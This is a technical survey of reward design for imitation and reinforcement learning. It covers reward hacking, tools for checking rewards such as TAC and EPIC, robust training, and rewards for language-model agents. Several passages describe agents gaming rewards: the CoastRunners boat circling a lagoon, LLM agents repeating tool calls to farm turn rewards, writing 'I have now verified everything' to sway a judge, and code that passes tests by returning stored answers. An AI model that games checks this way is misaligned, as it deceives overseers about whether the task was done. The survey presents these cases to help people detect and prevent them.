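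Wagenmaker and colleagues also tested whether the advantage came from more varied practice or from having better actions to choose from afterwards. In a simulated lifting task, practising with the ordinary clone and then choosing among the posterior clone's actions succeeded in 83% of attempts, while practising with the posterior clone and then choosing among the ordinary clone's actions succeeded in 29%. In this task, at least, the advantage came from the better actions.

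Training with a reward can also damage a policy that already works. In *Scaling by Diversified Experience for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to fold shirts, first from demonstrations and then by practice with a reward. Their algorithm makes an action more likely when its advantage is positive, meaning it turns out better than the policy's average in that state. During each update, the program also finds expert recordings that look similar to the robot's own experience and gives every expert action an advantage of 1, so each update includes some behaviour cloning.

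| Training after the first demonstrations | Success at folding |
|---|---|
| More demonstrations, no reward | 71% |
| Reward and similar expert recordings | 86% |
| Reward and random expert recordings | 79% |
| Reward without expert recordings | 21% |
| Reward and similar recordings, advantages calculated as usual | 0% |

The gain from 71% to 86% is weak evidence because it reflects only two more successes in 14 attempts (12 instead of 10). The collapse without expert recordings is much clearer.

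Keeping the demonstrations in training may also preserve behavior that the reward omits, such as the itch-scratching robot's gentleness, though an explicit limit on force would be safer.

### Choosing a combination

The studies used different tasks, so the recommendations below are based mainly on what each method requires. Practice is easier in a fast, accurate simulator than on a robot that can damage itself or needs a person to reset it.

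| Demonstrations | Task reward | Cost of practice | Recommended combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, with wide coverage | None | High | Cloning alone |
| Good, with narrow coverage | None | Low | SQIL, or adversarial imitation if a discriminator trains reliably |
| Accurate motions without actions | Penalties that protect the hardware | Low, in simulation | Motion tracking |
| Motions that show only a style | A reward for the task, such as commanded speed | Low, in simulation | Adversarial motion prior plus the task reward |
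| Few or clumsy, but successful | Reliable test of success | Moderate | Sparse reward with demonstrations in the replay buffer |
| Enough to estimate an expert's values | Reliable but sparse | Low | THOR, with a larger k for a less accurate estimate |
| Good, but with gaps | Reliable test of success | High | Posterior cloning, then a choice among sampled actions |
| Good, for a large pretrained policy | Reliable test of success | High | Cloning, then practice that keeps expert data in every update |
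| Good | Omits something important | Any | Cloning until the designer has corrected the reward |

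## Testing a reward and limiting the harm when it is wrong

Training on a task reward that omits something important can make a policy worse, even one that started out imitating an expert well. Designers can look for such faults in the reward itself, in the training records and in the agent's behaviour under new conditions. Some algorithms also try to limit the harm from faults that nobody has found.

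### What counts as reward hacking

A well-known case of reward hacking comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing around the course, as OpenAI's *faulty reward functions* explains. OpenAI assumed that a high score would mean a good race and trained an agent on the score. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. It crashed, caught fire and went the wrong way, yet scored about 20% more than human players, according to Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025).

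DeepMind (2020) treats the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. Without discounting, points based on a potential, such as distance along the course, would add up to zero over any closed loop.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. Let J₁ be a policy's expected return under the written reward and J₂ its expected return under the true one. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

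J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In CoastRunners, π finishes the race and π′ circles in the lagoon.

The main example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the written reward gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms. Cleaning only the attic then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although it is worth half as much to the owner, so the rewards are hackable. If the written reward instead gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, no plan scores higher than another plan that is worth more to the owner.

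That second reward is safe only if the robot never acts at random. A robot that cleans just the attic, and only on half of all days, averages 0.5 under both rewards. One that cleans just the kitchen every day gets 0 under the written reward but 1 under the true one. Skalse and colleagues prove that if all random policies are allowed, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives all policies the same value. The same is true if only nearly optimal or only nearly deterministic policies are allowed. For a finite set of policies, however, there are always unhackable rewards that are neither constant nor equivalent to the true one.

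The researchers acknowledge that their definition is strict. Two rewards can count as hackable even if no agent ever finds the bad policy. The definition also counts policies that do well on the true objective but badly on the written reward, and training would rarely find such policies if they are complicated.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a narrower definition of reward hacking. A written reward that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the reference policy. In a boat race, for example, circling in the lagoon is hacking if the reference policy usually finishes the race, but may not be if the reference policy never leaves the start. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired rewards are not hackable under this definition, provided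 the conditions of its theorem hold.

### More capable agents, worse results

A reward can work well for a weak agent and fail for a stronger one. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this with nine deliberately faulty rewards in four simulated environments. They trained agents on the faulty rewards and used the true rewards only for evaluation. They distinguish three types of fault. With misweighting, the reward includes the right quantities in the wrong proportions. With an ontological fault, it measures the intended concept by a different quantity, and with a scope fault, it measures only part of the relevant area or time.

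| Environment | Fault in the written reward | Type | True reward fell with larger networks | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
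| Covid policy | Too small a penalty for illness | Misweighting | No | No |
| Covid policy | No political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid (Atari) | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid (Atari) | Penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Health risk instead of treatment cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a highway. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the more numerous highway cars no longer had to slow down. Suppose ten highway cars and one ramp car all drive at 25 metres per second after a merge. If the ramp car stops instead and the others drive at 30, the average rises to 27.3 even though the ramp car never joins the highway.

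Pan and colleagues call such sudden changes phase transitions. They are dangerous because the true reward can improve with each larger network and then drop without warning. A positive correlation between the two rewards does not rule out hacking. In most cases the rewards correlated positively across runs of the same agent, but hacking still occurred.

The researchers also varied capability in other ways. In Riverraid, the reward with too little weight on smooth movement did no harm as networks grew, but with longer training the true reward rose and then fell. In the traffic environment, they rounded the agent's acceleration to coarser or finer steps. Finer steps left the written reward about the same but lowered the true reward. Because the task stayed the same, this is better evidence on continuous control than the table. In the table, four of the five faulty rewards caused harm in the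 continuous tasks (traffic and glucose) and one of four did in the discrete tasks, but these tasks differ in much more than their actions.

The glucose result also depends on whose objective counts as the true one. Larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, and Pan and colleagues judged the treatment by its cost to a patient with little money. A patient with good insurance might prefer the same treatment. The researchers also chose the faults themselves, so we can't infer from five failures in nine how often ordinary rewards fail.

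### How experts get a reward wrong

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed expert practitioners designing rewards under controlled conditions that imitated their usual work. Overfitting was common, with some rewards suiting the algorithm used to tune them but not others. The experts also tended to judge how good each state and action was in isolation. Because an agent maximises total reward over time, this led to rewards that misstated the task.

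The test task, Hungry-Thirsty, is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as little time hungry as possible, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty. At each step, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again. Practitioners had to choose only four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, yet they struggled to choose them correctly.

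In a simplified example, a designer gives a reward of 1 when the agent is fed and not thirsty, 0.8 when it is hungry but not thirsty, and 0 when it is both hungry and thirsty. These rewards rank the conditions in an order that looks right, but they can make never eating the best policy. Suppose that an agent commuting between food and water spends 40%, 30% and 30% of its time in the three conditions, so it averages 0.64 per step. An agent that stays at the water is always hungry but thirsty only 10% of the time, so it averages 0.72. Lowering the middle reward to 0.5 makes commuting better, with an average of 0.55 against 0.45 for staying. Any middle reward below about 0.67 has this effect, but the designer cannot find that range by looking at one state at a time.

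Checking a reward for overfitting takes more computation. Muslimani and colleagues trained three algorithms on each of their Hungry-Thirsty rewards, using 18 combinations of settings and ten random seeds for each algorithm, for a total of 540 runs per reward. In a larger task, a designer could at least train one other algorithm on the final reward before publishing it or using it on another robot.

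### Comparing returns with a person's ranking

Ranking example outcomes by hand, as Knox recommends, shows whether a reward is misaligned. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, or TAC, also measures how far the two rankings agree. For every pair of outcomes that a person has compared, a program checks whether the expected returns put them in the same order. Muslimani and colleagues then calculate

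TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)),

where P is the number of pairs in the same order, Q the number in opposite orders, X₀ the number tied only by the reward and Y₀ the number tied only by the person. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for reversed rankings.

They illustrate it with a car.

| Outcome | Person's rank | Expected return | Rank by return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives safely | 1 | 10 | 1 |
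| Stays parked | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Arrives safely 90% of the time, otherwise crashes | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Crashes | 4 | −50 | 4 |

Four outcomes make six pairs. The reward ranks five correctly but puts the gamble above staying parked, so TAC is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Lowering the return for a crash from −50 to below −90 would correct the ranking. A reward of 1 for arriving and 0 otherwise makes the same mistake and also ties staying parked with crashing, which reduces TAC to 3/√(6 × 5), or about 0.55.

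The coefficient gives every pair the same weight. A reward that swapped only the top two outcomes would also score 0.67, even though it would make never driving the best policy. The designer therefore needs to see which pairs the reward ranks wrongly, as well as the score.

Scaling the reward does not change TAC, and neither does potential-based shaping, provided that the runs have the same distribution of starting states and never end. If a clip stops early, the potential of its last state remains in the sum and can change the ranking, so the designer should compare unshaped returns or remove that term.

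Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners in 2025. For each choice, a participant saw two rewards for Hungry-Thirsty and an expert's ranking of 12 runs. From these alone, participants chose the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time. They did so 93% of the time when they also saw each reward's TAC, and 95% when they saw a plot of the rankings as well. Participants also reported a lower mental workload. But the expert's ranking came from the task's own measure of success, so it was more consistent than a person's would usually be.

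In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave another 11 practitioners a harder task: tuning eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a game with continuous controls. Each participant received 15 judgements that one of the researchers had made about pairs of video clips. All of them could see the returns of both clips in each pair, and six also saw the TAC. Agents trained on these six participants' rewards landed on the target in 63% of attempts on average, compared with 20% for the other five.

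The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042, one-sided), but the groups were very small and the results varied widely. The group without TAC had a reported mean and standard error of 0.20 each, which is possible only if one participant's reward nearly always worked and the other four almost never did. One more successful participant would have doubled that group's average. Tuning was also still laborious, taking an average of 44 adjustments with TAC and 50 without.

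The same paper therefore trains a reward model to maximise a smooth version of TAC, which replaces each right-or-wrong count with tanh(αΔG). Here ΔG is the preferred run's return minus the other's, and α sets how sharply the score changes with ΔG. The loss for one pair never exceeds 2, however strongly the model disagrees with the label. The usual cross-entropy loss is about 10 when the model disagrees by 10 points in return, so a few mislabelled pairs can influence it much more. In Lunar Lander and two simulated robot tasks, reward models trained this way matched or outperformed those trained with cross-entropy.

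### Comparing two reward functions

Sometimes the designer already has a trusted reward and wants to know whether a new one describes the same task. Adam Gleave and colleagues developed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) for this in a paper published in 2021. It first converts each reward R to a standard form,

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

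where E is the average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. If R contains a shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the averages subtract exactly that term again. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of transitions, and the distance is

√((1 − ρ)/2).

Rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling have a distance of 0, and opposite rewards have a distance of 1. A designer can use this distance to check a program that is supposed to add potential-based shaping. If the distance from the original reward isn't 0, the program has changed something else.

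Two rewards separated by a small EPIC distance can still differ seriously. A correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.1, but the rewards might differ mainly in how they score a rare crash. EPIC also ignores added constants, so the distance between the walking robot's step penalty of −1 and its alive bonus of +1 is 0, even though the penalty favours falling at once and the bonus favours standing still. To detect this difference, the designer has to represent the end of an episode as a state that gives a reward of 0 forever and include that state in the sample. Comparing the returns of complete runs, as TAC does, reveals the problem directly.

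Muslimani and colleagues point out that methods like EPIC require a trusted reward for comparison, which designers often don't have. TAC requires a person's time instead.

### What to measure during training

The designer can't predict from either comparison what an agent will discover, so they also have to monitor training. The total reward is of little use because it also rises when the agent is hacking the reward. This invented record shows what a useful log for the racing boat might contain.

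| Training steps | Points from targets | Share of course completed | Races finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 200 | 20% | 0% |
| 3 million | 600 | 70% | 55% |
| 5 million | 700 | 80% | 60% |
| 7 million | 1,100 | 15% | 0% |

The last row shows the boat moving into the lagoon. If the reward has several terms, the log should record each separately, before and after weighting. The video should be checked when the total rises because one term has grown while another has fallen sharply. Saving the policy often makes it possible to return to the 60% version after a sudden drop.

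Designers should keep the success measure out of both the reward and the choice between candidates, at least for the final test. Suppose a search trains 40 policies that each succeed half the time, and tests each in 20 episodes. The best will score around 74% by luck alone, but retesting it on new episodes would give about 50%. Designers also need to check that the measure records what they care about. The backward-hopping humanoid in the BIRD study, for example, did well on its benchmark's own reward.

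In some applications, nobody can measure the true objective during training. Pan and colleagues suggest comparing the new policy with a trusted one that people have judged acceptable. A detector runs the new policy and measures how much its action probabilities differ from the trusted policy's in the states it visits. They tested three detectors on five groups of policies. The best detector for each group ranked a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one between 71% and 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But every detector fell below 60% on at least one group, and a designer would not know in advance which to use. A policy may also differ greatly from the trusted one because it is better.

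In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) recommend keeping a public record of reward design decisions. A Reward Report lists the feedback and performance measures that the designers considered, their reasons for the specification, and the conditions for revising the report after testing. Such a record would make it easier to notice when a system moves to a setting where nobody has checked its reward.

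### Training for the worst plausible reward

A designer who suspects that a reward is slightly wrong can specify a set of plausible rewards, U, and train the policy that does best under the worst of them:

maximise over π the minimum over r̃ in U of J(π, r̃).

One way to solve this is to train an opponent that chooses the reward while the agent chooses the policy. For some sets of rewards, an ordinary algorithm solves the same problem if it includes a bonus for entropy, the randomness of the policy's choices. Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine described this link in 2021, and *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa and colleagues, 2026) builds on it.

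Take a single choice in which left pays 1 and right pays 0.8. Let d be the amount by which an action's true reward falls short of its written one, and let U contain every reward for which

exp(d for left) + exp(d for right) ≤ 2.

Either reward can then be up to about 0.69 lower than written, but only if the other is higher. If the agent always goes left, its reward may be as low as 0.31. If it chooses by tossing a coin, the worst case is 0.9, because a loss on one side requires at least an equal gain on the other. The best policy goes left 55% of the time and has a worst case of 0.905. For any policy, the worst case equals the expected written reward plus the entropy minus log 2, so maximising reward plus entropy gives the same policy.

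This protection is narrow because an entropy bonus spreads the agent's choices across actions without identifying which one is dangerous. If going left would break a machine worth 50, the true reward lies far outside the set, and the robust agent still goes left 55% of the time. Widening the set to include such a loss would make the agent choose almost uniformly at random, so it would still break the machine about half the time.

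A related method penalises the agent for departing from a reference policy. If the reference policy takes an action 1% of the time and the agent always takes it, the penalty is log 100 (about 4.6) multiplied by a chosen weight. This uses some information about which actions are normal, but it only helps if the reference policy is safe.

### Removing rewards that differ only by shaping

Liu and colleagues argue that the usual reward sets waste the opponent's effort because they contain many rewards that rank all policies identically. In their example, an agent starts in one state and has two actions, which give rewards r₁ and r₂ and both lead to a second state. Each reward can be anything from 0 to 1, so the set is a square. Potential-based shaping adds the same amount to both, so only the difference r₁ − r₂ affects which action is better. Each diagonal line along which r₁ − r₂ is constant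 can therefore shrink to one point, which reduces the square to a line.

The choice of that point can change which policy is robust. If r₁ and r₂ are the only rewards the agent can receive, the worst reward in the square is 0 for both actions, so every policy has the same worst case. If we instead represent each diagonal by its point with r₂ = 0, the first action's reward can be −1, so the robust choice is the second action. If we use the point where the two rewards average 0, the robust choice is a coin toss. Under any one reward, shaping shifts the return of every policy equally, but the shift can differ between rewards, which can change which reward is worst. Liu and colleagues' proof that the worst-case value stays the same sets the potential of the starting state to 0, so that shaping leaves each return unchanged. Their program enforces this condition only approximately.

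In practice, a neural network learns a potential, and the program subtracts the resulting shaping term from the reward before an ordinary policy update. The researchers compared this method with standard robust training on eight tasks, with five seeds each. One version used an entropy bonus, and the other used a reference policy.

| Task | Control | Gain with entropy bonus | Gain with reference policy |
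|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Continuous | 10.7% | 12.7% |
| Walker2d | Continuous | 18.3% | 33.6% |
| HalfCheetah | Continuous | 17.2% | 107.7% |
| Humanoid | Continuous | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Reacher | Continuous | 18.4% | 12.1% |
| Adroit Pen (robot hand) | Continuous | 19.9% | 37.3% |
| Seaquest | Discrete | 37.7% | 36.4% |
| Pong | Discrete | 12.2% | 17.3% |

The median gains are about 18% and 25%. Tasks with scores in the thousands dominate the paper's own averages, which combine raw scores on very different scales. The new method also had a higher worst-case return in a separate grid task where the opponent searched the set directly.

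However, the scores in the table come from the original reward without any error, so they mainly measure how well the agents learned. The learned potential may simply make learning easier, as ordinary shaping does. A more direct test on Walker2d disturbed the rewards during training and evaluated the agents on the original reward. With the largest disturbance, standard robust training returned −260 and the new method −188, and neither agent walked usefully. A random potential gave −226, so the choice of potential matters. Without disturbances, standard robust training returned about 2,860 and the new method about 3,390. The disturbance therefore reduced the new method's return by slightly more, although its final return was still higher.

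### Errors that the set does not contain

The designer also has to choose the set of plausible rewards, and can get it wrong in the same way as the reward. In the parcel version of the corridor, the agent earned 8.1 for reaching G without the parcel and 7.29 for carrying it there. Suppose the designer allows the reward at G to be anything between 5 and 10, separately for arrivals with and without the parcel. In the worst case the reward is 5 for both kinds of arrival, and the agent still earns more by leaving the parcel behind (4.05) than by carrying it (3.65). Widening the range doesn't help, because the worst case lowers both rewards equally.

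The robust agent carries the parcel only if the set allows a lower reward for arriving without it than for arriving with it. If the reward with the parcel stays at 10, the set must include a reward below 9 for arriving without it. A designer who writes such a set must already suspect that the parcel matters, and could put it in the reward instead.

Unfamiliar conditions are harder to include. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes a robot whose reward depends on a program that recognises types of terrain. The designer didn't anticipate lava, so when the robot meets it, the program's classification is meaningless, the reward is arbitrary, and the robot may drive in. A set of possible rewards that allows only small errors around that reward offers no protection. The designer could add a detector for terrain unlike anything seen during design and allow large errors there, which would make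 the robot avoid such places. But if the detector flags everything as unfamiliar, the robot will get its best worst-case reward by not moving.

### When the reward is right but the goal is wrong

In the CoinRun experiments of Langosco and colleagues, the agent was correctly rewarded for reaching the coin but learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin had always been during training. None of the checks on the reward function would have revealed this problem. The returns rank runs correctly, so TAC would be 1, and the EPIC distance from the true reward would be 0. Using a set of plausible rewards that included "reach the end" would not have helped either, because both goals give the same reward for every successful run in the training levels.

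Only levels that separate the two goals can show which one the agent has learned. Including a few of these levels in training can also prevent much of the failure. Langosco and colleagues randomised the coin's position in 2% of levels, which made a large difference even though an agent that always ran to the end would lose at most 0.2 out of 10 per level on average.

To plan such a test, a designer can list the features that always accompany the goal in training, such as its position, colour or background, and change them one at a time. The test should record how often the agent reaches the intended goal and how often it follows the old feature instead. If an agent ignores a moved coin in 10% of levels, 30 test levels have a 96% chance of revealing at least one failure. After adding the changed levels to training, the designer needs new levels for the final test, with feature combinations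 the agent has not seen.

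## Rewards for language-model agents

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To train it by reinforcement learning, a designer treats the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. This is a discrete control problem, often with more than 100,000 possible actions. A language-model agent also writes tool calls, which are commands that another program carries out, and reads the results before it continues. Each exchange of a tool call and its result is called a turn.

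### Rewarding answers that a program can check

A verifiable reward comes from a program that checks the result, for instance by comparing an answer with the known solution or by running tests on code. It usually pays 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and compares them with each other. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, give the advantage of answer i as

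A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose the model writes four answers to a sum and two are correct. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Training makes every token of the correct answers more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, within a limit on how much one update can change the model.

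| Correct answers out of four | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | – |

The model learns nothing from a group of four answers if all are right or all are wrong. This happens in 12.5% of groups for a question the model answers correctly half the time. For a question it answers correctly 1% of the time, it happens in 96% of groups, which is the usual problem with a sparse reward.

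Training often includes the penalty for departing from a reference policy, with the starting model as the reference. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, write the objective as the average of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

over questions x and answers y, where π is the model in training, π₀ the starting model and β the weight of the penalty. The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the starting model is right 20% of the time and β is 0.5, correct answers gain a factor of 7.4 and the trained model is right 65% of the time. With β at 0.05, it is right almost always.

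This penalty can preserve abilities that the reward does not measure, but it does not distinguish an honest answer from one that fools the checker, because both receive a reward of 1. Suppose the starting model solves a hard problem 0.1% of the time and fools the checker 0.4% of the time. The best policy then fools the checker four times as often as it solves the problem, whatever the value of β.

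### One score for a whole conversation

A customer-service agent may need 20 turns to cancel a flight, and an outcome reward arrives only at the end. GRPO gives all 20 turns the same advantage. *T2SPO* (2026) describes an agent that makes a redundant search and then the right purchase. If the run scores above average, training reinforces the search along with the purchase.

Comparing the same turn across several runs doesn't isolate that turn's effect. By the tenth turn, one agent may have the right reservation open and another the wrong one. As *RTPO* (2026) points out, the difference in their outcomes then reflects earlier turns and later chance as well as the tenth turn. GiGPO, mentioned in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), therefore groups actions by the state in which the agent took them.

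A designer can also reward each turn. The table compares two ways of doing this for an agent that has to cancel one of a customer's flights. The progress reward is the change in the estimated chance of success, and the other gives a reward of 0.1 for every valid tool call.

| Turn | Chance of success, before → after | Progress reward | Reward per valid call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the reservation | 0.5 → 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
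| Looks it up again | 0.6 → 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Cancels the right flight | 0.6 → 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Cancels the wrong flight | 0.6 → 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.1 |

If finishing the task gives a reward of 1 and each call adds 0.1, an agent that finishes in five calls gets 1.5. An agent that looks up the same reservation 40 times and never finishes gets 4. The progress reward has the form γV(s′) − V(s), which *T2SPO* gives as the learning signal for a turn without a task reward. This is a difference of potentials, so the agent loses any credit for progress when it loses that progress.

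The estimate V may be wrong, particularly if it comes from another language model. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025), for example, uses a language model to judge individual steps. An agent might learn to write "I have now verified everything" because that raises the judge's estimate. If the shaping reward is a difference of potentials, the undeserved credit cancels out by the end of the run, unless the algorithm normalises the rewards at each turn separately.

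*CM2* (2026) prevents reward farming more directly. It scores each turn of the dialogue against its own checklist, with item weights that add up to 1. Each item can be rewarded only once, so repeating a tool call earns no further reward.

### Turn rewards that made an agent worse

In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) trained agents to handle airline customers in a simulation called Tau-Bench. A conversation counts as a success if the airline's database ends up in the correct state. The researchers tested each agent four times on each of 50 new tasks.

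A tool call earned a turn reward of 1 if it exactly matched a reference solution, 0.3 if it only read data, and 0.1 if it changed the database without matching. Training used MT-GRPO, a version of GRPO that adds normalised turn rewards to the normalised outcome reward. The table shows the results for a 30-billion-parameter model.

| Reward and algorithm | Training steps | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0 | 58.0% |
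| Outcome only, GRPO | 480 | 54.0% |
| Outcome only, MT-GRPO | 60 | 68.0% |
| Turn rewards, MT-GRPO | 187 | 54.0% |
| Turn rewards, with a weaker outcome term | 251 | 56.5% |
| Calibrated turn rewards | Not stated | 69.5% |

The agent needs to read reservations, but the reward of 0.3 did not reliably encourage it to do so. In a failed run, a read-only call had an advantage of about 0.05 from the turn reward and about −0.87 from the outcome, so training discouraged the call. Modecrua and colleagues then measured which calls distinguished successes from failures. Read-only calls were equally common in both, so they set the reward for those calls to 0. Calls that changed the database without matching the reference solution were more common in failures, so they set the reward for those to −0.1.

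The researchers attribute 70% of the 14-point gap between outcome-only and uncalibrated turn rewards to a difference in learning rate. Calibrated turn rewards beat the outcome reward by 1.5 points, or three conversations out of 200. With a smaller model, training with calibrated rewards produced scores between 59.1% and 66.7%, compared with 63.8% without reinforcement learning. This experiment gives little reason to prefer turn rewards and shows that plausible ones need testing.

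*ProActor* (2026), which trains agents to schedule tasks at the right moment, also found mixed results. With one version of its reward, scoring whole runs gave a timing reward of 0.137, compared with 0.121 for scoring turns. With another version, scoring whole runs gave 0.079, compared with 0.142 for scoring turns. The reported spreads overlap in both cases.

### Penalties for length and format

Long answers cost money, so designers sometimes subtract a small amount from the reward for each token. Dividing by the group's standard deviation can make this penalty much stronger than intended. Suppose a model writes four correct answers, two with 1,000 tokens and two with 3,000, and the penalty is 0.01 per 1,000 tokens. The rewards are 0.99, 0.99, 0.97 and 0.97. Their standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1, the same as for two correct and two wrong answers.

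If all four answers are wrong, the same penalty reinforces the shortest wrong answer, which may be a one-line guess. Applying the penalty only to correct answers prevents this. Leaving out the division keeps the penalty small in both cases.

GRPO can also affect answer length without an explicit length penalty. The version that Hou and colleagues describe averages each answer's contribution over its tokens. Other things being equal, training therefore discourages each token of a wrong 1,000-token answer four times as strongly as each token of a wrong 4,000-token answer.

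Conversations raise a related problem when a program stores each turn as a separate training example. Suppose one run succeeds in five turns (reward 1) and another fails in 15 (reward 0). The average reward is 0.5 over the two runs but 0.25 over the 20 examples. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026) proposes averaging over runs and setting each run's weight explicitly. How much the difference matters depends on how run length relates to success and on the optimiser.

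Format rewards are given for output that a program can read, such as an answer in a marked box. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), earlier work on tool use also rewarded matching tool names and the share of calls that ran successfully. *MUA-RL* gives a reward of 1 for completing the task within the rules and 0 otherwise, so an agent gets no reward for well-formed but useless calls. A format reward can still help a model that rarely produces a readable answer. However, if all the answers in a group are wrong, normalisation gives even a tiny format reward the same weight as a large one.

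### Passing tests and other proxies

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers on reinforcement learning for programming. Its main advice is to base the reward on the most reliable check the task allows. This table adds what each check can miss.

| Task | Usual reward | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Writing or translating a program | Passing tests | Behaviour that no test covers |
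| Completing a fragment of code | Similarity to the original code | Other code that works equally well |
| Describing code in words | Overlap with a reference description | Whether the description is accurate |
| Repairing a security flaw | Similarity to a reference patch | Whether the flaw is gone |

Test results are a sparse signal, so designers often add a denser one, such as similarity to a reference solution. A weighted sum of the two can reward broken code more than working code. If tests have a weight of 0.3 and similarity has a weight of 0.7, a program that fails the tests but has a similarity of 0.95 earns 0.665, while one that passes with a similarity of 0.3 earns only 0.51. Masud and colleagues recommend counting the extra signal only after the tests pass, as the Posterior-GRPO method does with its reward for good reasoning.

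Tests are still a proxy, because a function that should sort any list can pass three tests by returning three stored lists. Tests withheld from training would expose this. When both a proxy and a reliable check are available, Masud and colleagues suggest reporting how well their rankings agree and monitoring whether the reward keeps rising after accuracy stops improving. They also recommend testing each reward term by removing it, as researchers did with the walking rewards.

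### Reward models and overoptimisation

No program can check whether an essay is helpful, so designers train a reward model, a network that learns from people's comparisons to predict which of two answers they would prefer. Its predictions serve as the reward.

A reward model is most reliable on answers like those in its training data. If those answers have at most 300 words and people preferred the more detailed ones, the reward model may learn to give one point per 100 words. A 900-word answer would then earn 9 points, even if readers liked it no better than a 100-word one. Training a language model on this reward therefore encourages answers longer than any in the reward model's training data.

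In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied overoptimisation by using a large reward model in place of human judges and training smaller reward models on its ratings. As they optimised a language model against a smaller reward model, the score from the smaller model kept rising, while the score from the large model rose and then fell. A penalty for diverging from the starting model can limit this overoptimisation, but the designer needs new human ratings to find out when to stop.

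Masud and colleagues warn that a learned evaluator can also become unreliable as the models it rates change. A test suite gives the same result for the same program every time, which is one reason to prefer it wherever it measures the right thing.

### Does imitation only memorise?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the language-model version of behaviour cloning. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on tasks whose rules changed after training.

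In one task, the model had to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model followed directions through a city. It gave its moves as compass directions in training and as "left" or "right" in the test. Every prompt stated the current rule. Both methods started from the same fine-tuned model, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, and used the same amount of compute.

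| Task under the new rule | Starting model | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation from images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The card figures are success rates, and the navigation figures are the share of correct steps. The pattern was similar when the appearance changed instead of the rule. One model started with a 16.7% success rate on routes outside New York. Training on New York routes raised that rate to 77.8% with reinforcement learning and lowered it to 11.1% with SFT.

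Reinforcement learning still needed some imitation first. Without it, every run on the card task failed, because the model gave rambling responses from which the program could not extract an answer to reward. But when Chu and colleagues started from a model already heavily fine-tuned by imitation, reinforcement learning could not restore its performance under the new rule.

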